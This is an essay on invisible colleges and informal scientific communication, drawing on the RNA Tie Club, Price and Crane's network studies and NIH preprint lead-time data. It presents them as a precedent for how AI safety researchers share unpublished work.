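# Invisible colleges and informal scientific communication as a precedent for AI safety networks

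## Invisible colleges and the comparison with AI safety

An invisible college is an informal group of active researchers in one specialty who work at different institutions and share their results before publishing them. Members talk, write letters, pass drafts around and meet at small conferences, so they often learn about new work months or years before people who wait for the journals. Sociologists began studying such groups in the 1960s. AI safety researchers, who work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, may be able to learn from these older cases.

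### The RNA Tie Club

The RNA Tie Club is a well-documented example from molecular biology. By 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick had worked out the structure of DNA, and it seemed likely that the order of its four bases determined the order of the twenty kinds of amino acid in a protein, but nobody knew how. The physicist George Gamow, who had no direct experience in biology, founded the club in 1953 or 1954 (accounts differ) to solve the problem.

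Gamow chose the members. There were twenty, one for each amino acid, and four honorary members, one for each building block of RNA, as Fry recounts in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (2022). They were biochemists, physicists and mathematicians, including Richard Feynman and Edward Teller. The club was partly a joke, with its own embroidered tie, and it never held a meeting of all its members. Gamow travelled constantly, carried news between members and encouraged them to circulate informal papers. The size limit came from the number of amino acids, not from how many people might have something useful to say about the code.

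Crick set out his own answer in *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*, an eighteen-page note that went to members around January 1955. Gamow had suggested that amino acids fit directly into cavities in the DNA, each shaped for one kind. Crick objected that DNA has no such cavities, only a specific pattern of hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold its two strands together. He proposed that a special enzyme joins each amino acid to a small "adaptor" molecule, which then attaches by hydrogen bonds to the matching stretch of the template, putting the amino acids in the right order. In the simplest version there would be twenty adaptors and twenty enzymes. The proposal was right in its essentials, and biologists now call the adaptor molecules transfer RNA.

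Crick never published the note. The first public talk on the idea was in London in February 1956, and a short version appeared in print a year later. Club members therefore learned of the idea about thirteen months before the London audience and about two years before people who only read journals.

The members did little with this advantage. Watson wrote back within weeks, "Dislike adapters." In April 1955 Gamow and another member, Alexander Dounce, discussed the code at a symposium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but according to Fry neither mentioned Crick's idea. Paul Zamecnik was also there. He and a colleague at Harvard, Mahlon Hoagland, were separating the components of protein synthesis in the test tube, without a theory to guide them. Over the next two years they found first the enzymes and then transfer RNA.

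Neither Hoagland nor Zamecnik had heard of the adaptor hypothesis. Hoagland learned of it in late 1956, when Watson came to hear about the new results and explained what they meant. Hoagland later recalled being "astonished and a bit miffed". Crick learned of transfer RNA only in January 1957. The two sides had nearly met at a conference in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956, but Zamecnik left before Crick's talk, and Crick either missed Zamecnik's or did not see its implications.

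Fry's evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the club's privacy held back the discovery of transfer RNA. Hoagland and Zamecnik discovered it anyway. When Crick spoke in public, the audience was hostile. Sydney Brenner, a close colleague of Crick's, recalled biochemists objecting that if there were twenty such enzymes, they would already have discovered them. He was recalling this 58 years later, so his account should be treated with some caution. When the theory reached the Harvard laboratory, it did some harm. Crick expected an adaptor to be about three units long. Transfer RNA was about sixty, so he decided that it must be raw material for something smaller, and the laboratory spent 1957 to 1959 searching in vain for the pieces. Fry prefers the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's explanation for the two-year gap, which is that molecular biologists cared about codes and information while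 biochemists cared about isolating molecules. If that is right, an open mailing list might not have helped much.

The benefits to insiders are just as hard to pin down. According to *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, the members' letters and documents partly inspired Crick's thinking about how DNA, RNA and protein relate, which is some evidence that membership was worth having. Members also kept writing to the club. Crick and Brenner addressed a private note to it, *Some Footnotes on Protein Synthesis* (1959), nearly five years after the first one. But Marshall Nirenberg of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), who was not a member, deciphered the first word of the genetic code in 1961, working with Heinrich Matthaei.

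Outsiders who never heard of the right note and gave up or worked on something else leave no such trace. Even the notes stayed hard to get. Wellcome Collection's *The RNA Tie Club*, a catalogue entry for part of Watson's papers, lists material for a book of the club's correspondence and papers, which Watson and two other members planned in the 1970s but never published.

### From Boyle's letters to Price and Crane

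The phrase "invisible college" goes back at least to the 1640s. In October 1646 Robert Boyle, then nineteen and later one of the founders of modern chemistry, wrote to a former tutor about a "new philosophical college" that valued knowledge only for its usefulness. Technical Education Matters' *the invisible college 1645 1658* (2010) quotes the invitation that followed, which said that if the tutor brought "good receipts or choice books" (receipts are recipes), he would be "extremely welcome at our invisible college". Historians still dispute who belonged to it. People have identified it with the founders of the Royal Society since the eighteenth century, but historians now generally doubt this. According to *New Light on the Invisible College* (1974), people have since applied the name almost indiscriminately to any informal group of scientists.

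The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the term "invisible college" a modern meaning in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. Price argued that there were now so many scientists and papers that nobody could keep up by reading, so researchers fell back on select groups of up to about a hundred people, small enough to handle through personal contact. Harvey (2012) reprints the central passage in *Social Research Glossary*. Members send each other preprints and even "pre-preprints" of work in progress. They also travel a circuit of research centres and summer schools until, over a few years, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". They are more loyal to the group than to the institutions that pay them, and membership brings prestige as well as news.

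The sociologist Diana Crane narrowed the idea in the 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*. Crane defined an invisible college as a communication network of "a subgroup of researchers within a ..." (quoted in Harvey). In Crane's account, a research area contains many separate groups of collaborators, typically gathered around a productive scientist, and the invisible college links those groups through their leading members.

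Price and Crane differ on who is left out. Price described the college as everyone who counts in a specialty, so a researcher is either in it or not. Crane described it as a small group at the top of a larger structure. A doctoral student with no contacts elsewhere is outside that group, but may hear most of the news from a supervisor who is inside. The researchers who are really cut off are those whose collaborators have no link to the group either.

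Crane also distinguished invisible colleges from what sociologists call schools, whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and shut out criticism, sometimes by founding their own journal to avoid referees from other areas. The leaders of invisible colleges, by contrast, kept up ties with other research areas and brought ideas in, Crane thought. That may be right, but Harvey objects that this approach records the exchanges that worked and ignores those that failed or that nobody attempted. The Tie Club fits Crane's account awkwardly, because it recruited across several disciplines and its most important idea still took almost two years to reach the biochemists who were finding the molecule.

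Harvey also complains that the theory tends to be circular: rapid growth needs invisible colleges, so a rapidly growing science must have one. An ordinary alternative is that an exciting field attracts ambitious people, who then get to know each other. Both explanations predict tight networks in fast-growing fields, but the networks cause the growth only in the first.

Crane acknowledged that the early research could settle little. *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), Crane's short look back at the book, describes a small conference that Price held in an office at Yale for the few people then working on these topics. They wanted to know whether scientists formed social groups or simply read each other's work without ever being in touch. Surveys showed that they did form groups, but the data were very limited, each study covered a single moment, and the research focused much more on how scientists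 communicate than on what they communicate. Finding that a network existed did not show what an outsider missed. Crane called the model built on this research "in a sense, highly speculative".

The economist Deirdre McCloskey was less neutral about these groups. In *Invisible Colleges and Economics* (1991), she explained Price's term as "the old-boy network of Big Science". She worried mainly about the visible college, the colleagues down the hall, who lose out when each scholar's real community is a set of fellow specialists around the world.

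### How results travel

Formal communication is publication open to anyone, and informal communication is everything else: talk, letters, drafts, private documents and closed meetings. A preprint is a paper that its author circulates before a journal publishes it. It can be either formal or informal, since the author can post it publicly or mail it to a few friends.

Here, an insider is a researcher who receives a field's unpublished results, and an outsider is one who doesn't. A researcher can be an insider in one network and an outsider in another. Crick was an insider on the theory of the genetic code but an outsider on the biochemistry, and he first heard about transfer RNA on a visit to Hoagland and Zamecnik's laboratory, at about the time they announced it in print. Lead time is how much earlier an insider learns of a result than someone who waits for publication, and it varies a lot.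 According to Cobb's *The prehistory of biology preprints* (2017), David Green, a biochemist who chaired an early preprint network, put its members' lead over journal readers at six months to a year. For the adaptor hypothesis, the lead was about twice that or more.

Peer review and priority, the credit for being first, work differently when scientists share their work privately. In peer review, a journal asks other experts to judge a paper before accepting it. A private draft may get quicker and franker comments, but the author picks the readers and nobody else sees what they said. A published paper has a public date to support a claim to priority, but only the recipients of a private note can vouch for its date, and other scientists may not cite it for years. Crick's 1955 note was first cited in 1960, by Fry's count, when biologists had already accepted that transfer RNA was the adaptor.

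Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through contact and practice and never fully write down, such as how to keep an unreliable experiment working. Published papers leave it out, so an outsider who waits for publication may never learn it, which is worse than learning it a year late.

### What the comparison is for

For any invisible college, we should find out whether it speeds up its members and whether it shuts out people who could have contributed. Exclusion doesn't always slow the field. A network might save its members a year and only deny outsiders the chance to make the discovery first, which is unfair to them but no loss to knowledge. But an outsider might have the missing piece and never hear that anyone needs it, and then the whole field is slower. Evidence of unfairness is much easier to find than evidence of slowness, so it is worth noting which one a given study has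 found.

Once they noticed, some fields organised the circulation of preprints, some opened it to everyone and some wrote rules for their closed meetings. Insiders did not always welcome the change. In 1961, after six years of circulating private notes, Crick refused to join a larger preprint scheme that the NIH was setting up.

AI safety research, which includes work on making models behave as their developers intend, has informal channels that resemble those of earlier invisible colleges. Researchers share drafts in private documents and meet at invitation-only events. Some of the work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and part of it is never published. Lead times like those in 1950s biology would be a serious handicap in AI safety, where the systems under study change within months.

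A precedent can show that a mechanism is real, give a rough idea of its size, and reveal which remedies people tried and who fought them, but it can't show that the mechanism is equally strong elsewhere. Members of Gamow's Tie Club relied on the post, whereas an AI researcher can put a paper online in an afternoon. Molecular biologists in 1955 also had few commercial reasons for secrecy, and nobody thought that a note about amino acids might be dangerous in the wrong hands. That danger is the justification for some secrecy in AI safety, so classified research and cryptography are closer precedents on this point than the Tie Club. The known precedents are also a biased sample, because historians write about the networks that produced something famous.

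The evidence is of several kinds, which vary in strength. Surveys of who talks to whom can establish that a network exists and who is at its edge. Measurements of the delay between private circulation and publication quantify lead time, and case studies of laboratories trying to copy each other's work show what papers leave out. Mathematical models can be used to explore whether more communication is always better for a field. Biology and physics both tried organised preprint exchange, with very different results. Closed meetings, classified and company research, and the parallel histories of secret and open cryptography show what happens when somebody can restrict sharing. There are both statistics and experiments on who gets left out, and the experiments are the best guide to cause because somebody deliberately changed the conditions and watched what followed. For AI safety, the evidence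 is what its researchers and organisations have disclosed about how drafts circulate, who gains access and what they are doing to widen it.

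## Surveys of who talks to whom in science

The obvious way to find out whether a specialty has an invisible college is to ask its researchers whom they talk to. When sociologists map the answers as a network, they call the study a sociometric survey.

In the late 1950s, Menzel reported in *Planned and Unplanned Scientific Communication* on interviews with the biochemists, chemists and zoologists at one prominent American university. Scientists in such interviews tended to say that much of their news came from talk, some of it unplanned. But members of an invisible college work at different institutions, so a survey of one campus gets only one side's account of their conversations. Later researchers instead chose a topic, listed the people who had published on it, and asked them about their contacts, usually by post.

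### How a sociometric survey works

A made-up specialty has twelve people, labelled A to L. A talks regularly to B, C, D, E and F. B also talks to G, H, I and J. K and L talk only to each other. Only ten of the 66 possible pairs talk, and most people have a single contact, yet ten of the twelve belong to one network. News that reaches A can get to everyone else in that network through at most one intermediary. If C retires, the other nine stay connected, but if A and B both retire, the remaining eight have no contacts.

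With a hundred people the analyst needs some algebra. The usual method, which the sociologist James Coleman developed, starts from a table M with a row and a column for each person. The entry M_ij is 1 if person i names person j, and 0 if not. Multiplying the table by itself gives

(M²)_ij = Σ_k M_ik × M_kj

which counts the people k whom i names and who in turn name j. C names A and A names D, so the entry for C and D is 1, although C and D have never spoken. Multiplying again finds chains with two intermediaries, such as the one from C through A and B to G. The analyst can carry on until no new links appear.

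The results can depend on seemingly minor rules. Suppose A is too busy to return the questionnaire. If the analyst counts a tie whenever either person reports it, the map stays the same, because B to F all name A. If the analyst requires both people to report it, A, C, D, E and F disappear, and the largest network shrinks from ten people to five. This is worrying because busy, well-connected people are probably the most likely to throw away a questionnaire.

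### What the early surveys found

In *Collaboration in an Invisible College* (1966), Derek de Solla Price and Donald Beaver studied one of the groups through which the NIH circulated preprints in the 1960s. They used the group's own papers, rather than a questionnaire, to see who wrote with whom. They found a small core of authors who wrote repeatedly and a large floating population who mostly appeared once, often as coauthors of someone in the core. Records like these don't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't show conversations or whether members who wrote nothing read the papers they received.

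Crane used a questionnaire for *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists* (1969), an article in the *American Sociological Review*. The respondents were rural sociologists who had published on how new farming methods spread. Crane set two tests in advance. If the specialty had a social organisation, its authors should have more ties with each other than with people who had never published on the topic, and some should be much more involved in it than others.

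It isn't clear that the specialty passed the first test, because respondents named people outside it as often as people inside it. A blog summary of the article, *Diana Crane* (2011), gives the split as 49 to 51. Crane replied that the outside choices were scattered, with only one outsider named by more than ten respondents. That seems fair, since there were far more people outside the specialty, and a small specialty that attracts half of the choices is getting far more than its share. But the group was not closed, since half of its ties led outside it.

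On the second test the result was much clearer. Crane sorted the researchers by how much they had published on the topic and whether they were still working on it:

| Group | Papers on the topic | Still working on it? | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
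| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

The eight high producers were about 5% of the 147 people, and the transients were almost 60%. Respondents in the other groups gave a high proportion of their choices to the high producers, who had also supervised many of their theses and co-written papers with them. A tie to one of these eight could bring a less productive scientist into a large network of communication and influence. Crane compared this to what sociologists call a social circle, in which each member knows only a few of the others.

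For the 1972 book, Crane added a second specialty, the mathematics of finite groups (algebraic systems with a finite number of elements), and found much the same structure. Finding it in two such different subjects is some reason to think the pattern is general.

The best-known numbers come from *Informal communication among scientists in sleep research* (Crawford, 1971), which found that 73% of the scientists in the field belonged to one informal network. A core group within it received a disproportionate share of the contacts, and its members published more and were cited and read more than the rest. Information that reached the core could get to 95% of the network through at most one intermediary.

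The 95% is a share of the network, so it comes to about 69% of the field. About three in ten sleep researchers were either outside the network or further from the core than that. These figures only measure where news could go. If each person passes on a given result half the time, someone one intermediary away from the core has a one in four chance of hearing it by that route. Zamecnik was one step away from the adaptor hypothesis at the Oak Ridge symposium but didn't hear of it.

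Zaltman (1974), in *A note on an international invisible college for information exchange*, reported the first sociometric evidence of an invisible college that crossed national borders. The college was a small elite in high-energy physics whose members were in fairly frequent contact. Other physicists thought its members were doing the most important work in the field, which was partly to be expected because Zaltman had used ratings of professional standing to help identify the group. The more useful finding is that intermediaries, who were not key people themselves, connected the key people with others and acted as gatekeepers, so an outsider in such a field may need to know an intermediary much more than a famous physicist.

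These studies are not fully independent. Crawford and Zaltman were both at Price's small conference at Yale with Crane, and they shared a hypothesis and a method. Crane thought that later studies had mostly supported the 1972 book. One exception is *Communication and Work Patterns among Productive Scholars in Psycho-Educational Research*, for which West and Hoerr (1985) sent questionnaires to the 62 most prolific authors in two education journals. They did not find robust support for the invisible college hypothesis. Education research may be less tightly organised than physics. Researchers may also have looked for invisible colleges in the fields where they already expected to find them.

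*A Study of Social Organization in Science in the Age of Computer-Mediated-Communication* surveyed researchers on excessive daytime sleepiness to test whether the invisible college had survived the arrival of email. It found that 79% of respondents used computers for informal communication, and that this brought in more scientists, especially peripheral ones. An invisible college still existed, but it now shared its role with conversations on the electronic networks.

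### How much of this could be chance

In *Informal Contacts in Science* (1971), Belver Griffith, Marilyn Jahn and James Miller compared scientists' contacts with a model in which people meet more or less at random. They found that most contacts were close to random, except those of the most productive scientists.

It takes surprisingly few random contacts to connect most of a field. Suppose that each scientist has c contacts on average, spread at random over a large field, and that a share S of the field ends up in the main network. A scientist is outside that network only if none of their contacts is in it, which happens with probability e^(−cS). Therefore

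S = 1 − e^(−cS)

For Crawford's sleep researchers, S is 0.73, so c is about 1.8. If the researchers had each had 1.8 contacts on average, chosen at random, roughly the same share of them would have been connected. This assumes that Crawford counted anyone with some chain of contacts to the rest as part of the network. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of an organised group.

Crawford's result about the core is much less likely to arise by chance. With 1.8 random contacts each, the average scientist can reach only about five others directly or through one intermediary, since 1.8 + 1.8² is about 5. A small core could reach 95% of a large network this way only if its members had far more contacts than most. Griffith, Jahn and Miller's exception for the most productive scientists fits this. If "invisible college" is to be a meaningful term, it should refer to the core and its unusual reach,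 since we should expect most scientists to be connected somehow.

In the random model, the other 27% are left out by chance, and a small increase in contact would bring most of them in. If the average rose from 1.8 contacts to 3, the connected share would rise from 73% to 94%. Chance surely doesn't explain every real case, and some fields do exclude people. But finding isolated researchers in a survey isn't enough to show that anyone excluded them.

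### Whether the answers can be trusted

In a passage from the 1972 book that Collins (1974) quotes in *The TEA Set*, Crane accepted that scientists may forget some of their contacts and may be biased towards reporting the prestigious ones. Crane went ahead because no better measure was available. That is reasonable, but the bias matters here because it favours the main finding. If people remember a chat with a famous scientist and forget a longer one with a postdoc, the map will show the famous scientist in the middle, whether or not much news came from them.

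Collins also quotes a survey by the sociologist Jerry Gaston, in which a theoretical physicist said of colleagues who don't know where they get their ideas that "six months after they hear the idea they forget who suggested it". Collins's own, more basic objection was that questionnaires can at best trace information people can put into words, and so miss tacit knowledge.

Other critics questioned how surveys drew the boundaries of a specialty. Daryl Chubin, who compiled a long bibliography of research on invisible colleges, argued that sociologists had defined a scientific specialty in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Crane's survey, for example, counted everyone who had published on a topic, including 86 people who wrote a little and left, but excluded well-informed colleagues who had never published on it. If Crane had left out those 86, the same eight high producers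 would have been 13% of the specialty instead of 5%, and the group would have looked more cohesive.

Nicholas Mullins, who had also been at Price's meeting, thought that scientific groups pass through stages, from loose contacts to a tight cluster and eventually, if the group lasts, to an established specialty with its own jobs and journals. On this view, a survey shows a group at only one stage. Two fields with very different maps might be the same kind of field at points ten years apart in their development, and a tight network might be about to break up.

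### Thanks in journal articles

Recent researchers have measured informal help without questionnaires by counting the acknowledgments in which authors thank people who commented on a draft. *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact* (Danús, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) collected these acknowledgments on a larger scale than a postal survey could. Its data covered 129,750 political science articles by about 86,000 authors, published from 2003 to 2023, according to Reissman's *Want To Succeed in Academia?*, an article from the university where several of the researchers work.

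The team built one network from coauthorship and another from acknowledgements, and measured how central each scholar was in both. They then compared centrality with three measures of success: the number of articles, the h-index and the Euclidean index. A scholar's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The Euclidean index is the square root of the sum of the squared citation counts of a scholar's papers, so one very highly cited paper counts for more than several moderately cited ones.

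The network of acknowledgements was larger, denser and less hierarchical than the network of coauthors, and it predicted success better. Times Higher Education's *Informal research ties ‘more important’ than co-authorship* (2026) reports that about a quarter of scholars were never acknowledged by anyone, and that these scholars did significantly worse on standard citation measures. The gap remained when the researchers compared scholars of the same gender, seniority, region, type of method and institutional prestige.

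The result also holds outside political science. For *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, Rose and Georg (2021) collected acknowledgements by hand from more than 5,000 published papers. They found that informal networks predicted the impact of both researchers and papers better than coauthor networks did, and that scholars tend to help those who have helped them.

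In political science and finance, a few people write a paper and a helpful colleague gets a line of thanks. In a large laboratory, the same colleague might become the fifteenth author, and the networks of coauthorship and acknowledgements would differ less. *The structure of informal support in the production of scientific knowledge*, an analysis of ten leading sociology journals from 2000 to 2009, similarly argues that small teams use loose networks of support to make up for their lack of resources. Acknowledgements may therefore not be equally informative in every science.

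Acknowledgements are also an imperfect sign of who is an insider. Someone thanked for comments on a draft has usually seen it, so being thanked is good evidence of early access to at least one result. Never being thanked is weaker evidence of lacking early access, since a person can read many drafts without commenting on any. Acknowledgements may be at least as biased towards prestigious names as the questionnaires, because an author chooses whom to thank and has a reason to mention a famous reader whom a journal's referees will respect.

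### Do ties make people productive?

These findings don't establish that informal contacts make scientists productive, because productive scientists also attract contacts. People write to them, invite them to events and want their comments on drafts. A good supervisor or a well-funded laboratory could also provide both the contacts and the papers, without either causing the other.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in output between a network's members and everyone else. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 strong ones write ten papers each, 80 ordinary ones write two each, and contacts have no effect on anyone's output. If the network includes 15 of the strong researchers and 20 of the ordinary ones, its members average 5.4 papers and everyone else averages 2.6. A survey would show that members are twice as productive, but the difference would be due entirely to selection.

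Comparing similar researchers works only if we can measure the relevant traits. In this example, the gap would vanish if we could match strong researchers with strong ones. Suppose instead that we can only see who works at a prestigious institution. Suppose also that 16 of the strong researchers and 24 of the ordinary ones work at one, and that members of each group are as likely to join the network there as elsewhere. Comparing people within each type of institution then reduces the average gap only from 2.8 papers to about 2.3, so most of the spurious gap remains.

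The main problem with reading the political science result as cause and effect is that the characteristics Reissman lists, though sensible ones to match on, don't include how good a scholar's work was before anyone thanked them. Two associate professors of the same gender, at equally prestigious universities in the same region, using the same methods, can still differ greatly in ability. Sandra González-Bailón, the senior researcher on the study, nevertheless told Times Higher Education that scholars should put effort into building structures of support because "the investment will pay". That may well be good advice, but it goes further than the evidence. The description of a related project, PDRI-DevLab's *Does the hidden college contribute to a gender gap in academic success?*, also blurs correlation and causation. It begins by proposing to study the "effect" of informal networks on success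 and ends by calling them a "correlate" of it.

It would help to know whether the ties or the success came first. The most promising tie in Crane's survey is the one between a student and a thesis supervisor, because it usually forms before the student has published much. If students of the high producers did better later on, their own fame could not have earned them the tie. But high producers can pick the most promising students, so the students' later success might still reflect selection. The transients are just as hard to interpret. Perhaps some of them gave up because nobody told them what was going on. Others may have written one paper out of a thesis and never intended to write another, and so had no reason to look for contacts. A single questionnaire sent after they had left can't distinguish the two groups.

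*Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, models the effects of coauthor networks on the number of papers scientists publish separately from their effects on prominence, meaning high-impact publications. It finds that differences in these networks largely explain the gender gaps in productivity and prominence among mid-career researchers. But scientists choose coauthors partly for their ability, so a scientist's network is partly a result of earlier success.

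Probably both happen and reinforce each other. A good early paper brings contacts, and their news and criticism improve the next paper. None of these studies can show how much each effect contributes. This matters a lot in practice, because adding outsiders to the mailing list for papers should make them more productive if contacts matter more, but would leave their output about the same if selection does.

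A scientist who receives drafts learns of new work early, even if the drafts arrive only because the scientist was already successful.

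## Measurements of the delay between private circulation and publication

In the 1960s William Garvey and Belver Griffith ran a project for the American Psychological Association (APA) that followed results in psychology from the first conversation about them to their arrival in libraries. They designed sixteen studies for it (Garvey and Griffith, 1964, *The structure, objectives, and findings of a study of scientific information exchange*).

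### From first talk to journal

A researcher first tells the nearest colleague about a result, often before finishing the work. Once the researcher can give a fairly complete account, talks to small groups soon follow, as do theses, technical reports and drafts. Some authors also spoke at the APA's annual convention, where they got about ten minutes and had to have finished the work at least six months earlier. They submitted the article six to nine months before it appeared, according to Garvey and Griffith's chapter in Montgomery's *The Foundations of Access to Knowledge*. Abstracts and reviews came last.

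The purpose of communication changes as findings spread. *Communication and information processing within scientific disciplines* (Garvey and Griffith, 1972) describes early stages in which authors get feedback that improves the work, and later stages in which scientists evaluate and select results and build them into a tested body of knowledge. An outsider who relies on reviews therefore gets more trustworthy information, but very late.

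Garvey, Lin and Nelson (1970) put numbers on more of these stages in *Communication in the Physical and the Social Sciences*. Their averages are for articles that ended up in leading journals:

| | Physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the research | 12 months | 12 months |
| From finishing it to starting a draft | 2 months | 2 months |
| From starting a draft to submitting it | 4 months | 7 months |
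| First informal report, before publication | 16 months | 26 to 28 months |
| Last informal report, before publication | 9 months | 15 months |
| Researchers in the area who knew the main content before publication | 84% | 70% |

Social scientists took three months longer to write the article, and their journals took four months longer to publish it. Someone who heard the first report of a social science result was more than two years ahead of journal readers. The researchers counted talks at national meetings as informal, so not all of the early communication was private. Far more people can attend a national meeting than can get onto an author's mailing list.

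Authors usually stopped giving reports once they started writing the article. This left a quiet period of nine months in the physical sciences and fifteen in the social sciences. Over half sent out drafts in that time, but anyone who had missed the reports and didn't get a draft had to wait for the journal.

These averages leave out work that never reached a journal, such as Crick's adaptor note.

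### Who heard late

Garvey and Griffith thought few people eagerly awaited any particular article, because productive researchers, at least at major institutions, had usually heard about the work before publication, though their own experiment suggests that many other people had not.

In one study, researchers printed lists of the manuscripts accepted by four APA journals with long backlogs, including the authors' names and addresses, nine to twelve months before the articles were due to appear. Inquiries reached 91% of the authors, who received four on average. Among the people who wrote in, 87% first learned of the work from the list and only 4% had heard or read a report of it, even though 70% of the authors had already reported their main findings somewhere.

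The experiment found readers whom the informal network had missed, but it doesn't show that 87% of psychologists were uninformed, since people who already had the paper had no reason to ask for it. Only four in ten of these readers had done research in the area, about one in ten had published an article on it, and almost a quarter were studying for an advanced degree. Some were probably just curious, but more than half of those who had received the paper and had time to read it had contacted the author again or planned to, so many seem to have been trying to get into the network.

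The APA also tried out an exchange of preprints. As quoted by the science writer Daniel Garisto, it found that the people who needed preprints most "are frequently not the recipients". It identified these people as young scientists, those at small institutions and those in less developed countries. The finding did not include a measurement of how often they missed out.

Garvey, Lin and Nelson found that authors mostly sent preprints to colleagues working on the same topic. The next largest group of recipients knew the author's earlier work and had asked to see future manuscripts. A newcomer is unlikely to be one of those colleagues and may not know whom to ask for manuscripts. Fewer than one author in twelve routinely used an organised exchange.

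### What members of the NIH groups reported

The best-known figures on lead time come from the groups through which the NIH mailed preprints to biologists from 1961 to 1967. In its final questionnaire, the NIH asked members how much earlier, on average, information had reached them this way than in a journal. Heenan and Weeks (1971), in *Informal Communication Among Scientists*, give the answers:

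| Lead over the journal | Share of answers | Value for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months | 5% | 15 months (assumed) |
| 6 to 12 months | 32% | 9 months |
| 3 to 6 months | 31% | 4.5 months |
| 1 to 3 months | 29% | 2 months |
| None | 1% | 0 |
| 1 to 3 months later than the journal | 2% | −2 months |

The last column takes the midpoint of each category, except for the top one, which has no upper limit. Weighting each value by its share gives a mean of

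0.05 × 15 + 0.32 × 9 + 0.31 × 4.5 + 0.29 × 2 − 0.02 × 2 ≈ 5.6 months

The median is lower. Counting up from the bottom, 32% of the answers are below three months and 63% are below six, so the middle answer falls between three and six months. If the answers in that category are evenly spread, the median is

3 + 3 × (50 − 32) / 31 ≈ 4.7 months

The NIH put the average lead at about five to six months. Heenan and Weeks objected that its categories were of unequal width. Combining the two shorter ones gives 60% of members a lead of one to six months and only 32% a lead of six to twelve, so they argued that the average could not be five to six months. That doesn't follow, because a minority of much longer leads can raise the mean above most of the answers, and the category midpoints give a mean of 5.6 months. Their objection is stronger against using the mean to describe a typical member, whose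 lead was under five months.

The midpoints are still guesses. If everyone's true figure was at the low end of their category, the mean would be only 3.7 months. The mean has no upper limit, because the top category is open-ended. Each extra year in that category's average would add 0.6 months to the overall mean but would not change the median.

A bigger problem is that members estimated these delays from memory, each averaging over many papers. The NIH sent the questionnaire at almost the same time as the letter announcing that the groups would close, and only 29% of members returned a usable response. Those who missed the service most were probably the most eager to reply, and they had some reason to remember it as fast. Comparing the date on each paper with its journal publication date would be much better, but as Cobb notes, there is no archive, or even a list, of what the groups circulated.

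While defending the scheme, David Green estimated the delay at six months to a year. That looks high, since only 37% of respondents reported six months or more. But six to twelve months was the most common answer in the group Green chaired, so he may have been describing what he saw there.

The lead differed a lot between groups. Researchers on interferon, a protein that cells make in response to viruses, had answered a similar question in August 1965. Of the 120 who replied, 5% put their lead at more than a year, 51% at six to twelve months, 40% at three to six and 4% at one to three, which gives a median of about 6.7 months by the same calculation. In the nucleic-acid group, which covered the genetic code, 82 members chose six to twelve months in the final questionnaire, 141 chose three to six and 152 chose one to three. The median among these 375 people was about 3.8 months.

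The two groups were asked slightly different questions. The nucleic-acid researchers compared the service with journals, while the interferon researchers compared it with their "previous sources of information", which for some would have included letters and talk. The service would probably have had a shorter lead over those than over journals, so the difference in wording is unlikely to explain why the interferon group reported longer leads.

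Delay at the NIH might explain some of it. The nucleic-acid group started in early 1966 and immediately attracted over 1,100 members. By then, according to Heenan and Weeks, the NIH was sometimes taking up to two months to send papers out, which shortened the members' lead over publication by the same amount. Authors also shortened the lead by submitting papers late. Cobb reports that journals had already accepted about a third of the articles the groups circulated, so for those articles members gained only the time between acceptance and printing.

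The nucleic-acid researchers gave almost half of the answers to this question, so they lowered the overall average. In the other six groups combined, the median among people who chose one of the same three categories was about 5.6 months.

All of these figures compare members with someone who reads only journals. As Heenan and Weeks pointed out, the NIH didn't ask what members would have heard informally anyway. A biologist whose friends already sent her their drafts gained little from a second copy, while one without such friends may have gained the full five months.

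### Faster journals and earlier citations

Journals could also shorten the delay by publishing faster. In high-energy physics, letter journals, which print short announcements of results, often took only "five to six weeks" to publish in the mid-1960s. Roth (2025), in *Formalizing Informal Communication*, takes the figure from Luisella Goldschmidt-Clermont, a librarian at the European physics laboratory CERN. Chemists had adopted a similar format. In a 1965 survey that Ewart Jones cites in De Reuck and Knight's *Communication in Science* (1967), urgent preliminary communications made up about 10% of publications in chemistry.

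If an author sends out a preprint on the day of submission, its readers are ahead of the journal's readers by no more than the time the journal takes to publish. For such a letter, a physicist could therefore gain about five or six weeks at most. But letters were short, and Goldschmidt-Clermont observed that two out of three in particle physics had no full paper following them more than two years later. Outsiders learned the main result almost as soon as insiders did, but often had no published account of the details.

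That speed advantage has mostly disappeared. *Physical Review Letters*, the best known of these journals, is now hardly faster than other journals in its area and much slower than arXiv, the public online archive where physicists actually read papers, according to 4gravitons' *The Twitter of Physics* (2026).

Citations show how physicists use early access, and they don't depend on anyone's memory. *Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics* (Gentil-Beccot, Mele and Brooks, 2009) covers 4,839 articles published in five major journals in 2005. By the day of publication, those also on arXiv had already received 20% of the citations they would have two years later. The other 80% arrived over about 24 months, so the average head start was worth about six months of citations. The physicists who cited these articles before publication must have read them even earlier, since they had to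 write their own papers first.

The researchers counted citations in preprints as well as in journals, which is the right way to measure when people used a result. They also found that articles on arXiv collected far more citations overall. This is weaker evidence that early release makes a paper influential, because nearly everyone in the field was posting papers by then, and the few authors who didn't may have differed in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge for a similar comparison. Because anyone can read arXiv, posting there gave papers a head start without giving any group of readers a lead over another.

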